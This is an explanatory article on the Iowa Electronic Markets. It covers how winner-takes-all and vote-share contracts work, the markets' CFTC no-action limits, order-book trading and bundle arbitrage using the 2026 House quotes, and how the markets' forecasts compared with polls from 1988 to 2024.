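# The Iowa Electronic Markets and the choice between order books and automated market makers

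## What are the Iowa Electronic Markets, and how can a price be a forecast?

The Iowa Electronic Markets (IEM) are a group of small real-money markets in which people buy and sell contracts whose payoffs depend on future events, mostly elections. Faculty at the University of Iowa's Tippie College of Business run them for research and teaching, and the first opened in 1988. They are prediction markets, which operators run so that people can read the prices as forecasts. Commercial exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket now handle far more money, but much of the early evidence on how prediction market prices behave comes from the IEM.

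Pollsters ask a sample of voters whom they mean to vote for. The price in a prediction market instead reflects what traders expect other people to do, and how much money they will put behind that expectation. A trader may be a student in another state or a foreigner who cannot vote in the election.

### Two contracts and how to read their prices

A winner-takes-all contract pays $1 if a named outcome happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose the outcome is that the Democrat wins, and a trader puts the chance of that at 60%. On average the contract is worth 60 cents to her, so she expects to gain 5 cents by buying at 55 cents or selling at 65 cents. If every trader shared her view, only a price of 60 cents would last, and an outsider could infer the 60% from it. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reasons the same way in its *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment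 of Event Contracts* (2008): if traders see a 17 percent chance that someone will run for president, a contract paying $100 on that event should trade at around $17.

A vote-share contract pays $1 times a candidate's share of the vote. In the CFTC's example, the contract pays 40 cents if the candidate takes 40% of the votes cast for the two major candidates. A trader who expects a share of 52% will pay up to 52 cents, so the price is a forecast of the vote share.

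The same beliefs can produce very different prices on the two contracts. Suppose a trader thinks a candidate is equally likely to end with 49, 51, 53 or 55 percent of the two-party vote. The average is 52, so the vote-share contract is worth 52 cents to her. The candidate wins in three of the four cases, so the winner-takes-all contract is worth 75 cents. That higher price reflects the candidate's chance of winning, not a predicted landslide.

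What a price forecasts also depends on how the contract defines winning. The winner-takes-all market that the University of Iowa announced for 2016 was on the overall popular vote, not the presidency. Hillary Clinton won the popular vote but lost the Electoral College, so the Democratic contract won even though a Republican became president.

### What the reading assumes

The argument so far assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payoff. Few people do this when the sums are large, and most would swap a 60% chance of $100,000 for much less than $60,000. With $25 at stake, the difference between a gamble and its average payoff is too small for most people to care about, which is one reason small stakes make it easier to interpret a price as a forecast.

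A second reason is how the IEM creates contracts. It always sells and buys back a bundle containing one of each contract in a market for $1. Exactly one outcome will occur, so a winner-takes-all bundle always pays $1, and traders as a group can neither win nor lose. No trader therefore has to bear a risk that falls on everyone at once, the kind for which shareholders demand a higher return.

The bundle also means that prices need no correction for interest. Ordinarily, if a bank paid 5% a year, a contract certain to pay $1 in twelve months would be worth only about 95 cents today, so a price of 95 cents would mean certainty. On the IEM, a dollar spent on a bundle returns a dollar whatever the date, so money held in the market earns no interest. A trader does give up the interest her own bank would pay, but on $25 that is about a dollar a year.

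Hedging can also distort prices. A firm that would suffer under a Democratic Congress might pay 65 cents for a contract it thinks is worth 60, as insurance, and the price would then overstate the probability. A $500 account is too small for such insurance. Gruca and Rietz (2026), in *Forecasting 2026 Congressional Control*, looked for signs of this trading in the daily prices of the IEM and Kalshi. If prices already reflect what traders know, past price changes should not predict future ones. They found no significant momentum or reversal on the IEM but some momentum on Kalshi, which they think is consistent with large hedgers, speculators or momentum traders being active there. The IEM result deserves some caution, since a weak pattern could easily go undetected in a market with so little trading.

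Then there is disagreement, which raises the question of whose probability the price measures. Imagine strictly risk-neutral traders with equal sums to spend, each of whom stakes everything on whichever side looks cheap. A fraction *s* of them buy the contract at price *p* and get 1/*p* contracts per dollar. The rest buy the opposite contract at 1 − *p* and get 1/(1 − *p*) per dollar. Because contracts exist only in matched sets, the two totals must be equal:

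*s*/*p* = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*), and therefore *s* = *p*.

The price settles where the fraction of traders who think the contract underpriced equals the price. If their beliefs are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the average belief is 75%, but the price settles at about 67 cents, because two thirds of the traders put the probability above 67%. If traders are more cautious, and each chooses the size of the bet that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, the price equals the average belief weighted by each trader's money. A price can therefore differ from the average belief by several cents even when nobody has made a mistake, so it is safer to read 67 cents as "about two in three" than as a measurement accurate to the nearest percentage point.

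### From the Iowa Political Stock Market to the IEM

Three Iowa economists, Robert Forsythe, Forrest Nelson and George Neumann, started the Iowa Political Stock Market for the 1988 presidential election. A CFTC letter to Neumann summarised their purpose as finding out whether markets could gather information and predict elections more accurately than opinion polls. By the end of 1991 they and their collaborators had run nine markets: one on the 1988 election, two on the 1990 Senate races in Iowa and Illinois, three on the 1990 German parliamentary election (in Bonn, Frankfurt and Leipzig), and one each on elections in the Netherlands, Denmark and Turkey. The markets were tiny, with around 200 traders in the Iowa ones. The American markets had operated only inside Iowa.

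For 1992, the founders wanted traders from anywhere in the United States. They expected about 20 universities to join, including Northwestern, Caltech and UCLA, with fewer than 1,000 traders in all. They told the CFTC that most participants put in no more than $25, and some as little as $10. The name changed at about this time. The CFTC's *No-Action Letters Concerning the University of Iowa's Iowa Electronic Markets* (2005) lists correspondence about the "Iowa Presidential Stock Market" in December 1991 and about the Iowa Electronic Markets by March 1993.

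The IEM then grew and opened to more people. Newswise's *UI offers electronic stock market for New York Senate race* reported that the 1996 presidential markets had 7,000 accounts holding more than $200,000, or roughly $30 each. Victoria University of Wellington (2014) quoted the IEM's statement that anyone in the world could trade in the political markets when it asked the CFTC for permission to run a similar market.

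The subjects also extend beyond American elections. The IEM has run markets on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and the papers listed on its *Research* page include work on markets in film receipts, the success of new products and infectious diseases such as influenza. *Online Appendix for Designing Prediction Markets to Forecast Multi-Stage Elections* (Berg, Gruca and Rietz, 2021) describes a market on which two candidates would reach the runoff in the 2022 French presidential election. It had five contracts: Macron against Le Pen, Macron against someone unnamed, Le Pen against someone unnamed, two unnamed candidates, and no runoff. The unnamed candidates are included because the contracts must cover every possible outcome for a bundle to be sure to pay its dollar.

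### Who runs the markets, and under what limits

The faculty who run the IEM use it in class and study the data it produces, and colleagues at other institutions also teach with it. Outsiders can trade because, according to the Iowa Electronic Markets' *About IEM* page, interested traders improve the quality of the data. The director, Thomas Gruca, told The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, that the IEM is "not ever going to make any money" and that the staff use it all the time to train students, mainly in finance and economics. Its research purpose leads to some unusual attitudes toward insider trading. Thomas Rietz, a finance professor on the IEM's board, told the Tippie College of Business (2026) that someone who wants a price to contain as much information as possible should want insiders to trade, though he also saw problems with it.

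A trader may invest between $5 and $500. The Iowa Electronic Markets' *2026 U.S. House Control Winner-Takes-All Market* (2025) prospectus explains that the IEM charges no commission on trades, only a one-time fee of $5 to activate an account. Charging no commission helps the forecast. If there were a 2-cent fee on each purchase, a trader who thought a 60-cent contract was worth 61 cents would not buy it, and the price would not reflect her information.

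The limits also have a legal origin. In the United States, a futures market normally needs federal designation as an exchange, which brings heavy obligations. In December 1991 Neumann wrote to ask the CFTC whether its rules covered the Iowa market. The staff replied in February 1992 with a no-action letter, a statement that they would not recommend enforcement if the operators ran the market without designation. Their main reasons were that the market served only academic and experimental purposes and that its operators, four professors, were not paid for running it. They gave no opinion on state law and reserved the right to reconsider if the facts changed.

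A broader letter of 18 June 1993 replaced the first. According to the CFTC's 2008 account, it extends to contracts on elections, economic indicators and certain exchange rates. It caps what one person can risk in any one submarket at $500 and rests on the assurance that the IEM takes no profit. Replying to the New Zealand request, the CFTC (2014) filled in more of the terms:

| Condition | Political markets | Economic-indicator markets |
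|---|---|---|
| Traders allowed | 2,000 per election | 1,000 per submarket |
| Who may trade | primarily students, faculty and staff of participating universities | only such academic traders |
| Maximum investment | $500 | $500 |
| Advertising | none | none |

Some of this fits poorly with how the IEM has operated. A "primarily" academic purpose is hard to reconcile with an invitation to the whole world, and 7,000 accounts in 1996 is well above 2,000 traders per election, unless most of those accounts were idle or the figure pooled several submarkets. The 1993 letter does not cover film receipts or influenza, and the CFTC wrote only that the IEM operates "in part" under it. The agency does not regulate the IEM in the ordinary sense, although university publicity has sometimes said it does. Its staff issued the letter without asserting any jurisdiction.

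In its request, Victoria University of Wellington argued against the Iowa limits. It said that no study had shown that a cap of 2,000 traders improved accuracy, and that a low cap does harm because one person can move the price in a thin market, one with few traders or few waiting orders. It also calculated that $500 in 1992 had the buying power of $845 in 2014, and asked for limits of $850 and 5,000 traders per contract. The staff agreed to both, though the Iowa maximum is still $500. They still favored small markets, noting that in 2012 the CFTC had forbidden a commercial exchange, Nadex, to list much larger election contracts, and they thought low caps reduced the danger to the integrity of elections.

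### Two ways to organise the trading

The IEM uses an order book. Traders post offers to buy or sell at a stated price, called limit orders, and a trade takes place when someone accepts one. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, and the lowest price a seller will accept is the ask. Traders therefore set every price, and any money one trader gains on a contract comes from another trader. The operator takes no side and cannot lose money. The drawback is that a trader with something to contribute needs a counterparty, and if no one has posted an offer, there is no price to trade at.

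An automated market maker lets people trade without waiting for another trader. It is a formula that always quotes a price for every contract and takes the other side of each trade. The formula raises a contract's price when someone buys it and lowers the price when someone sells, so even a lone trader can move the forecast. The operator may have to pay out more than the traders paid in. In the best-known version, which the economist Robin Hanson devised, the operator's loss has a fixed upper limit, which the operator can think of as the price of the information.

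### The markets in 2026

The IEM is still running, and its home page lists contracts on politics, company earnings and stock returns. For the midterm elections of November 2026, it opened markets on control of the House, control of the Senate and the combination of the two. The House market has three contracts. One pays $1 if the Republicans win more than 220 seats, another if they win 218 to 220, and the third if they win 217 or fewer and so lose their majority.

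On the evening of 21 July 2026, the Iowa Electronic Markets' *Market Information* page for the House showed a best bid of 79 cents and a best ask of 87.4 cents for the third contract, which had last traded at 87.5 cents. Read directly as a probability, that last price gives a forecast of roughly 87%. The last prices of the three contracts added up to $1.185, most likely because they dated from different moments, but a full set can only pay $1. Dividing each price by the sum gives the normalised price, which is 74% for the third contract. A reader could honestly have reported either figure. The stakes were also small, since the IEM had issued 2,610 bundles and would pay out $2,610 in total, which six traders at the $500 limit could have supplied.

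The joint market's forecast changed over time. At the end of January 2026, bidders offered 51 cents for a Democratic House with a Republican Senate and 20.5 cents for Democratic control of both, according to the Iowa Electronic Markets' *Market Information* page for Congress. In the period that Gruca and Rietz studied, Democratic control of both chambers became the most likely combination on both the IEM and Kalshi. The two exchanges' separate Senate markets still had different favourites to win that chamber, which need not be an error on either side. If Democratic control of both chambers has a 45% chance, a Democratic House with a Republican Senate 35%, and Republican control of both 20%, the first combination is the most likely, but the Republicans still have a 55% chance of holding the Senate.

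## How does trading on the Iowa markets work?

The IEM issues contracts and buys them back only in $1 bundles, so a market always contains the same number of each contract. The 2,610 House bundles of July 2026 contained 7,830 contracts, of which 2,610 would pay $1 each whatever the election result. The IEM would pay out exactly what it had taken in, so, as its *Objects Traded in the IEM* page explains, it neither gains nor loses by issuing contracts.

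Few people want to keep a whole bundle, since it is certain to return exactly the dollar it cost. Someone who expects the Republicans to lose the House can buy a bundle, keep the contract that pays if they lose, and sell the other two. Gruca and Rietz (2023), in *Peering into the Black Box*, studied the orders in the IEM's winner-takes-all market on the 2020 presidential election. Of its 355 active traders, only 106 ever bought a bundle from the exchange. Every contract the other 249 held came from those 106, either directly or through other traders.

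### Limit orders and market orders

A trader who posts a limit order chooses the contract, price, quantity and expiry time, which is midnight the same day by default. The IEM keeps a queue of bids and a queue of asks for each contract. The highest bid and the lowest ask come first, and earlier orders go ahead of later ones at the same price. A trader can get ahead of a 79-cent bid by bidding 79.1 cents. According to the Iowa Electronic Markets' *Navigating in IEMXchange* guide, her screen shows the best bid, best ask and last trade price of every contract, with an asterisk when her own order is first in the queue.

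A market order names a quantity but no price. It trades at once with the best waiting offer, up to the quantity available at that price, and the IEM cancels the rest. On 10 March 2019, the cheapest asks for the Democratic contract in the 2020 market were 14 contracts at 68 cents and 10 more at 69.5 cents. A market order for 100 would have bought only the 14. One trader instead posted a limit order to buy 100 at up to 70 cents. It bought the 14, then the 10, and the remaining 76 stayed in the queue as the new best bid. The rule for market orders limits what a careless buyer can lose, because a single order cannot keep buying at worse prices.

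Traders on the IEM pay for everything in advance. A purchase stops when the buyer runs out of cash, and a sale stops when the seller runs out of contracts. Traders therefore cannot lose more than they have paid in, whereas on an ordinary futures exchange they put down a deposit and may end up owing more.

The same limits apply to a trader whose offer is waiting, so a bid for 500 contracts may come from someone who can pay for only 50. The Iowa Electronic Markets' *IEMXchange Account Reports* guide mentions that the exchange can declare an order infeasible, presumably because the trader no longer has the money or contracts to fill it.

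To bet against an outcome, a trader can buy a bundle and sell the contract for that outcome. On 21 July 2026, someone who doubted that the Republicans would gain House seats could have bought a bundle for $1 and sold the "gain" contract to a bidder for 11 cents. The other two contracts would have cost her a net 89 cents, and together they would pay $1 if the Republicans won 220 seats or fewer.

### The House quotes of 21 July 2026

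That evening, the Iowa Electronic Markets page for the House market listed the bids, asks and last prices below. The final column, which is not on the page, gives the lowest price at which a trader could have bought each contract immediately.

| Contract | Pays $1 if the Republicans win | Best bid | Best ask | Last price | Cheapest immediate purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | more than 220 seats | 0.110 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.120 |
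| Hold | 218 to 220 seats | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| Lose | 217 seats or fewer | 0.790 | 0.874 | 0.875 | 0.800 |
| Sum | | 0.990 | 1.204 | 1.185 | |

Because the IEM always trades a bundle at $1, traders can sometimes make a profit without risk, which they call arbitrage. If the bids sum to more than $1, a trader can buy a bundle from the IEM and sell its contracts to the bidders for more than she paid. If the asks sum to less than $1, she can buy one of each contract and sell the bundle back to the IEM for $1. Neither condition held on 21 July. A trader would have lost one cent by selling a bundle to the bidders for 99 cents, and 20.4 cents by buying one at the asks for $1.204. One type of order on the IEM's trading screen lets a trader sell a whole bundle at the current bids or buy one at the current asks.

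The first condition held for a few seconds in March 2019. After the trader described above bid 70 cents for the Democratic contract, the best bid for the Republican contract was 33 cents, so the two bids summed to $1.03. About three seconds later, another trader began buying bundles for $1 and selling them for $1.03. Gruca and Rietz inferred from the speed of the orders that this trader was using a computer. The same account took nearly every such opportunity in the market and made a total profit of $186.52 over 636 days.

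Similar arithmetic helps an ordinary buyer. Suppose a trader wants the "gain" contract, for which the lowest ask is 22 cents. She can instead buy a bundle for $1, sell the "hold" contract for 9 cents and sell the "lose" contract for 79 cents. She gets back 88 cents and has the contract she wanted for 12. In general, if *b* is the best bid for the contract she wants and *B* is the sum of the best bids for all the contracts in the market,

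price through a bundle = 1 − (*B* − *b*) = *b* + (1 − *B*).

For the "gain" contract this is 0.110 + (1 − 0.990) = 0.120. The three bids added up to 99 cents and a set costs $1, so a buyer could get any one contract for a cent more than its bid by buying a set and selling the other two contracts. This is cheaper than buying at the ask whenever the contract's spread is wider than 1 − *B*. Here 1 − *B* was one cent and the spreads were 11, 2 and 8.4 cents, so the bundle was cheaper for all three contracts.

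A trader can also sell indirectly. If she holds the "gain" contract, she can buy the other two at their asks and return the set for $1. On these quotes that would have left her with 1.6 cents, so she would have done better to sell directly to a bidder offering 11 cents.

The 12-cent price may have been available for hundreds of contracts or only one, because the page doesn't list quantities. The price also depends on two sales made one after the other, and a bid can disappear in between. A sensible buyer would sell the "lose" contract first, because she would then have only 21 cents at stake if the bid for the "hold" contract disappeared.

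Many traders overlook the cheaper route. In the 2020 market, 62.86% of market orders to buy were at a worse price than the best one available, compared with 11.21% of market orders to sell. On the eve of the election, for example, the Democratic contract cost 90.5 cents directly and 89.1 cents through a bundle. Traders can see the direct price on the screen but have to calculate the bundle price, which may partly explain why they overlook it. Gruca and Rietz estimate that such orders cost traders no more than about $590 in total.

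### Reading a forecast from the quotes

The simplest forecast is the last price. It records a real trade, but the trade may be old. The last price is the ask if a buyer accepted an ask, and the bid if a seller accepted a bid, so it can move back and forth across the spread while nobody's opinion changes. In the House market, the "lose" contract had last traded at 87.5 cents, but the page gave a low of 80.5 cents and an average of 81.3 cents for its recent trades, so most of the trading had probably taken place well below 87.5 cents.

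The same problem was more obvious in the five-contract market on joint control of Congress. On 31 January 2026, the Iowa Electronic Markets listed last prices of 73.5 cents for a Democratic House with a Republican Senate and 36 cents for Democratic control of both. At most one of those contracts can pay, but their prices added up to $1.095. Both last prices equalled the current ask, which suggests that buyers initiated the latest trades. This may be common, since in the 2020 market 218 traders submitted market orders to buy and only 100 submitted them to sell.

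The usual remedy is to normalise the prices by dividing each one by their sum, as Gruca and Rietz (2024) did in *Iowa Electronic Markets* to forecast the 2024 popular vote. But this spreads the error over every contract in proportion to its price, whichever contract caused it. In the House market, much of the excess came from the "gain" contract, whose last price was 22 cents when a trader could have bought it for 12. As a result, the "lose" contract's normalised price was 74%, although someone was then offering 79 cents for it.

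The midpoint between the bid and the ask is current, but an ask that nobody will accept counts as much as a serious bid. The "gain" contract's midpoint was 16.5 cents, again well above the 12 cents it cost to buy through a bundle.

The House quotes allow a better reading. A trader could have bought the "lose" contract for 80 cents and sold it for 79, so the forecast was 79% to 80%, at least for the unknown number of contracts that the bids covered. That precision depends on the bids summing to nearly $1. The Senate quotes on 5 December 2025 were much less precise. According to the Iowa Electronic Markets, the bids were 13, 22.5 and 2.5 cents, which sum to 38 cents, and the asks were 74, 65 and 40 cents, which sum to $1.79. The last price of the "hold" contract was zero, most likely because nobody had yet traded it.

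| Forecast that the Republicans lose their majority | House, 21 July 2026 | Senate, 5 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Last price | 87.5% | 38.0% |
| Normalised last price | 73.8% | 60.4% |
| Midpoint | 83.2% | 21.3% |
| Normalised midpoint | 75.8% | 19.6% |
| Best prices for selling and buying at once | 79% to 80% | 2.5% to 40% |

For the Senate, the calculation gives a probability anywhere from about 20% to 60%, and the higher figure is plainly an error. Normalising meant treating the "hold" contract's last price of zero as a forecast that the outcome was impossible, and dividing the missing probability between the other two contracts. The prices show only that traders were unwilling to buy at 40 cents or sell at 2.5. An automated market maker would have quoted a single price for each contract even with no other traders, though a price that few people have traded on also contains little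 information.

Quotes also depend on the time of day, because most limit orders expire at midnight unless traders choose otherwise. The Congress quotes date from 3:19 on a Saturday morning, when the bids summed to only 78 cents. The total may have been low partly because some bids had expired at midnight.

For their presidential forecasts, Gruca and Rietz also use a method based on bids and asks rather than last prices, which helped when stale prices distorted their vote-share forecast in August 2024. They look for a probability distribution over the Democratic vote share whose mean lies between the best bid and best ask in the vote-share market, and whose implied chance of a Democratic win lies between the best bid and best ask in the winner-takes-all market. Many distributions usually qualify, so they choose one that is as smooth and compact as possible. A trader who believed in it would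 have no reason to accept any of the standing offers. When spreads are wide, the two conditions rule out very few distributions, and the forecast depends more on the preference for smoothness than on traders' bids and asks.

### How the IEM settles a contract

According to the *IEM Prospectus*, the Iowa Electronic Markets (IEM) will take the result for the House market from the *New York Times* website at 5 p.m. on 4 November 2026, the day after the election, or as soon afterwards as the figures are available. If the site has not reported the results by midnight, the IEM will use the *Washington Post* website or, failing that, the next day's printed *Times*.

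The prospectus also settles questions that could lead to disputes. Members count for the party they belonged to at the time of the election, even if they switch later. A candidate nominated by both a major and a minor party counts for the major one. Non-voting delegates, such as those from Puerto Rico and Guam, do not count. If the result depends on run-off elections, the IEM waits until enough of them are over to determine it. Trading continues until settlement, when the IEM credits $1 per winning contract to the holders' cash accounts. Holders can withdraw the money or use it in another market.

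The Democrats had won at least 258 House seats by 22 November, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). That leaves the Republicans with at most 177 of the 435 seats, so the "lose" contract pays. A trader who bought it through a bundle for 80 cents in July makes 20 cents, and one who paid the ask makes 12.6 cents. The result is only weak evidence of which way of reading the July quotes was best, since all of them made this outcome the most likely.

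In the IEM's Computer Industry Returns Market, a new set of four contracts opens each month, one each for Apple, IBM, Microsoft and the S&P 500 index. The contract for whichever has the highest return pays $1. The IEM measures returns from the third Friday of one month to the third Friday of the next. If IBM rises from $100 to $104.75 and pays a dividend of 25 cents, its return is 5%. The IEM counts dividends for the three companies but not for the index, which slightly lowers the index's chance of winning and so the value of its contract.

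Wording matters most at the boundaries between outcomes, because a bundle is worth $1 only if exactly one contract must pay. On the market page for the 2026 Senate race, the "gain" contract pays if the Republicans have more than 53 seats, the "hold" contract if they have more than 49 but fewer than 53, and the "lose" contract if they have fewer than 50. Under the literal wording, no contract pays if they have exactly 53. This is almost certainly a mistake, and under the House prospectus the IEM's Steering Committee has the final say on clerical errors. A trader in the Senate market would still be wise to check the rules before buying.

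### Splitting a contract

The "lose" contract pays the same whether the Republicans end with 217 seats or 177, so its price doesn't show whether traders expect a narrow defeat or a rout. The Steering Committee can refine a market through what the IEM calls a spin-off, replacing a contract with new ones that divide up its range. For instance, it could divide the "lose" contract into one for 200 to 217 seats and another for fewer than 200. A trader with ten of the old contracts would receive ten of each new one. Exactly one of the new contracts pays whenever the old one would have paid, so she neither gains nor loses, and a bundle is still worth $1.

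The committee must announce a split at least two days ahead. Just before the split, the IEM cancels all waiting limit orders for the old contract, because someone who bid 79 cents for the whole range would not want to pay 79 cents for half of it.

Splits are particularly useful when nobody knows at the start which candidates will matter. The IEM's markets on the 2022 French presidential election opened with contracts on Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen and unnamed candidates. If a new contender emerged, the committee could split the "unnamed" contract into one for that person and one for everyone still unnamed. Adding a name was more complicated in the market on the pair of candidates who would reach the runoff, because, as Berg and colleagues show, it means splitting all three contracts that include an unnamed candidate. The market would grow from five contracts to eight, and from ten queues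 to sixteen, with the same traders to fill them. Each added contract also needs its own bidder before the bids can sum to nearly $1, so dividing the outcomes more finely can easily make every price in the market less certain.

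## How accurate have the Iowa forecasts been against polls?

Polls are the obvious benchmark for the IEM because both give estimates of candidates' vote shares throughout a campaign. In the largest comparison, *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) collected every national poll they could find for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, 964 in all. They compared each poll with the price in the IEM's vote-share market at the time, and the price was closer to the final result 74% of the time. All three were directors of the IEM, so the details of their method matter.

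### Matching each poll to a price

The sample has 59 polls from 1988, 151 from 1992, 157 from 1996, 229 from 2000 and 368 from 2004. When a pollster reported results for several groups, Berg and colleagues used likely voters if available, then registered voters, then all adults. Polls of likely voters tend to be the most accurate, so this rule favored the polls in the comparison.

In a tracking poll, the pollster interviews some new people each day and drops the oldest interviews. If the sample covers three days, Tuesday's report shares two thirds of its respondents with Monday's. To avoid counting the same answers twice, Berg and colleagues kept only every third report from a three-day poll, working backward from the last one before the election.

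They compared each poll with the last price before midnight on the final day of interviewing. By then, traders could have seen every earlier poll but not that one. If nobody traded that day, the comparison used the previous day's price.

Polls include undecided voters and minor candidates, and vote-share prices do not always add up to a dollar. Berg and colleagues dropped everyone except the Democrat and the Republican and rescaled both sets of figures to 100%. They then measured the error as

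error = |forecast margin − actual margin| / 2,

which is the same as the error in either candidate's share. Suppose a poll has the Democrat on 46%, the Republican on 42% and 12% undecided. Rescaled, that is 52.3% to 47.7%, a margin of 4.5 points. If the Democrat then wins by 51% to 49%, the poll's error is about 1.3 points. Last prices of 53 and 49 cents rescale to a margin of 3.9 points and an error of about 1.0, so the market wins this comparison. Ties went to the polls.

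The rescaling matters most for 1992, when the independent Ross Perot took a large share of the vote. Berg and colleagues left him out to make that year comparable with the others. They think this favors the polls, because the IEM's election-eve price was within 0.3 points of Perot's actual share.

### The results by election and by distance from the vote

The table gives the percentage of polls for which the price was closer to the result, with the number of polls in brackets.

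| Days before the election | 1988 | 1992 | 1996 | 2000 | 2004 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 93% (14) | 71% (69) | 91% (33) | 96% (49) | 66% (195) | 74% (360) |
| 66 to 100 | 55% (11) | 60% (20) | 91% (33) | 95% (39) | 89% (28) | 84% (131) |
| 32 to 65 | 8% (13) | 64% (22) | 94% (33) | 54% (57) | 83% (48) | 68% (173) |
| 6 to 31 | 53% (15) | 82% (34) | 81% (47) | 69% (59) | 69% (67) | 73% (222) |
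| Last 5 | 100% (6) | 83% (6) | 64% (11) | 68% (25) | 60% (30) | 68% (78) |
| Whole campaign | 58% (59) | 72% (151) | 87% (157) | 76% (229) | 70% (368) | 74% (964) |

More than a third of the polls came from 2004, so that election has a large effect on the overall figure. Weighting each election equally lowers the figure only slightly, to 72%. The 1988 market was the weakest. It had 155 active traders, all from the University of Iowa, and between 32 and 65 days before the vote it was less accurate than 12 of 13 polls.

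The market's advantage was also large, especially early on. Across all 964 comparisons, the average error was 3.37 points for the polls and 1.82 for the market. More than 100 days before the election, the polls' average error was 4.49 points and the market's was 2.65. In the last five days, these fell to 1.62 and 1.11. The paper also gives a market error of 1.20 for those five days, which weights each day's closing price equally, while the 1.11 figure counts a day's price once for every poll that finished that day.

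The market did best against the polls from 66 to 100 days before the vote, when seven of the ten party conventions took place. A party usually rises in the polls during its convention and then falls back, but Berg and colleagues found no such strong bounce in IEM prices. Pollsters ask how people would vote if the election were held today, and the honest answer may change during a convention. Traders are paid according to the November result, so those who have seen earlier bounces fade have no reason to pay more for a party's contracts during its convention. Some of the market's advantage therefore comes from comparing a forecast with a measure of current opinion, which is one reason critics object to raw polls as a benchmark.

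The forecasts were accurate even though the traders were not a representative sample. In the 2000 market, 75% of traders were men and 20% came from Iowa, which had about 1% of the country's population. Traders were typically young, white, well educated and from high-income families.

### How much 964 comparisons can prove

Berg and colleagues calculated the probability that the market would beat the polls as often as it did if each comparison were a coin flip. Over the whole campaign, the probability was 15% for 1988 and close to zero for every other year. But the calculation treats the polls as independent trials, even though they concern only five election results. If the price stays near the eventual outcome for three months, it beats nearly every poll taken in that time, so the market's 47 wins out of 49 in early 2000 may reflect little more than one good forecast that traders held for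 a long time.

A more cautious test counts each election once. The market was more accurate than the polls over the whole campaign in all five elections, which would happen one time in 32 if each were equally likely to come out ahead. That is still decent evidence, though much weaker than the near-zero probabilities imply.

A single poll is also easy to beat, because sampling error alone can throw it off by several points. Berg and colleagues therefore repeated the test against the average of the latest five polls. The market's overall share of wins fell from 74% to 71%, which they considered a small difference. The drop was larger for 2004, from 70% to 61%, and over the last 31 days of that campaign the market price was closer in only 40 of 97 comparisons. The 2000 election doesn't fit the explanation that averaging helps more as polls become more frequent, since the market won 76% of the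 time against both single polls and averages.

Two other checks changed little. The market's closing price was more accurate than the latest available poll on 75% of 1,464 days. Restricting the sample to 536 polls of likely voters gave nearly the same results as the full set.

### The night before the vote

The record of election-eve forecasts covers more elections because they are easier to collect. *Results from a Dozen Years of Election Futures Markets Research*, a handbook chapter by Berg, Forsythe and colleagues, reviews 49 markets on 41 elections in 13 countries. In the 15 national elections for which they had polls to compare, the average error was 1.91 points for the major final-week polls and 1.49 points for the market at midnight before the vote. Using the market's average price over the last week raised its error to 1.58 points.

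By either measure, the market beat the average poll in 9 of the 15 elections. A fair coin would land heads at least 9 times in 15 tosses about 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the market is usually more accurate on election eve. Much of the gap in average error comes from a few elections, notably the 1988 and 1992 US elections, in which the market did far better than the polls. In most of the others, it did about as well as the average poll.

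The market's worst election-eve forecast relative to the polls was in 1996, although it beat 87% of polls over that whole campaign. For most of the year the price was steadier than the polls and much closer to Bill Clinton's eventual margin. In the final days it moved away from the result and closed further from it than at any time since the Super Tuesday primaries in March. Berg and colleagues think that new traders bringing in a lot of cash caused the move, though only 41 people traded in the vote-share market in the last week, and the contracts they exchanged were worth $312. Both totals were the lowest for any of the five elections, which fits the chapter's finding that markets with more trading near the election forecast better. Presidential markets also did better than those on lower-profile American races, and markets with few contracts did better than those with many.

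Gruca and Rietz bring the eve-of-election record up to 2020:

| Elections | Markets | Contracts | Average error in vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential | 10 | 22 | 1.34 points |
| Other US | 15 | 53 | 3.35 points |
| Outside the US | 30 | 175 | 2.12 points |

The average error of the presidential markets has changed little since 2004. It was 1.33 points for the six markets up to then, so the four added since must have been about as accurate. This is reassuring because the designers could not have tuned the markets to elections that had not yet happened.

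The market's large errors came in the 1992 Democratic primaries, in its forecasts for Paul Tsongas in Illinois and Michigan and for Jerry Brown in Michigan. Primaries attract less attention than a presidential race and often have several candidates, and both features are associated with poor forecasts.

The average error is lower for foreign elections than for other American elections, but the two figures are hard to compare because the foreign markets had nearly six contracts each on average, against two in a typical presidential market. Many of those contracts were probably on small parties. A forecast for a party that wins 4% of the vote is unlikely to be off by 5 points, so including more small parties lowers the average error regardless of the traders' skill.

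Even an error of 1.34 points in one candidate's vote share can be enough to predict the wrong winner, because it changes the margin by nearly 2.7 points. The popular-vote margin was smaller than that in 2000, 2004, 2016 and 2024.

### The 2024 presidential election

The IEM forecast the 2024 election poorly. On 29 September, 37 days before the vote, its vote-share market gave Kamala Harris 54.5% of the two-party vote. That implied a margin of 9 points, wider than any in a presidential election since 1996. Its winner-takes-all market gave her an 85.7% chance of winning the popular vote. The next day, the *New York Times* polling average had her ahead of Donald Trump by 49% to 46%.

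Trump won the certified popular vote by 49.8% to 48.3%, or about 77.3 million votes to 75.0 million, so Harris's share of the two-party vote was 49.25%. The table shows the errors of the late-September forecasts by Berg and colleagues' measure, including two forecasts from the method that combines both markets' bids and asks.

| Forecast at the end of September 2024 | Harris's two-party share | Error |
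|---|---|---|
| IEM vote-share market | 54.5% | 5.3 points |
| Both IEM markets combined, mean | 53.5% | 4.3 points |
| Both IEM markets combined, median | 53.0% | 3.8 points |
| *New York Times* polling average | 51.6% | 2.3 points |

In 2024 the polling average also had the wrong candidate ahead, but its error was less than half that of the vote-share market. The market's error was nearly three times its average for the 1988 to 2004 campaigns, when traders did well by holding a steady view while the polls fluctuated. Traders were steady in 2024 too, and for most of the year before the June debate the price implied a Democratic margin of 5 to 10 points. The polls showed a closer race, which was nearer the actual result.

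Thin trading may explain part of the miss. In the 499 days up to 29 September, traders in the vote-share market exchanged 3,772 contracts worth $1,949, fewer than eight contracts a day. The winner-takes-all market was much busier, with 41,971 contracts worth $21,111, but its price still favored the eventual loser.

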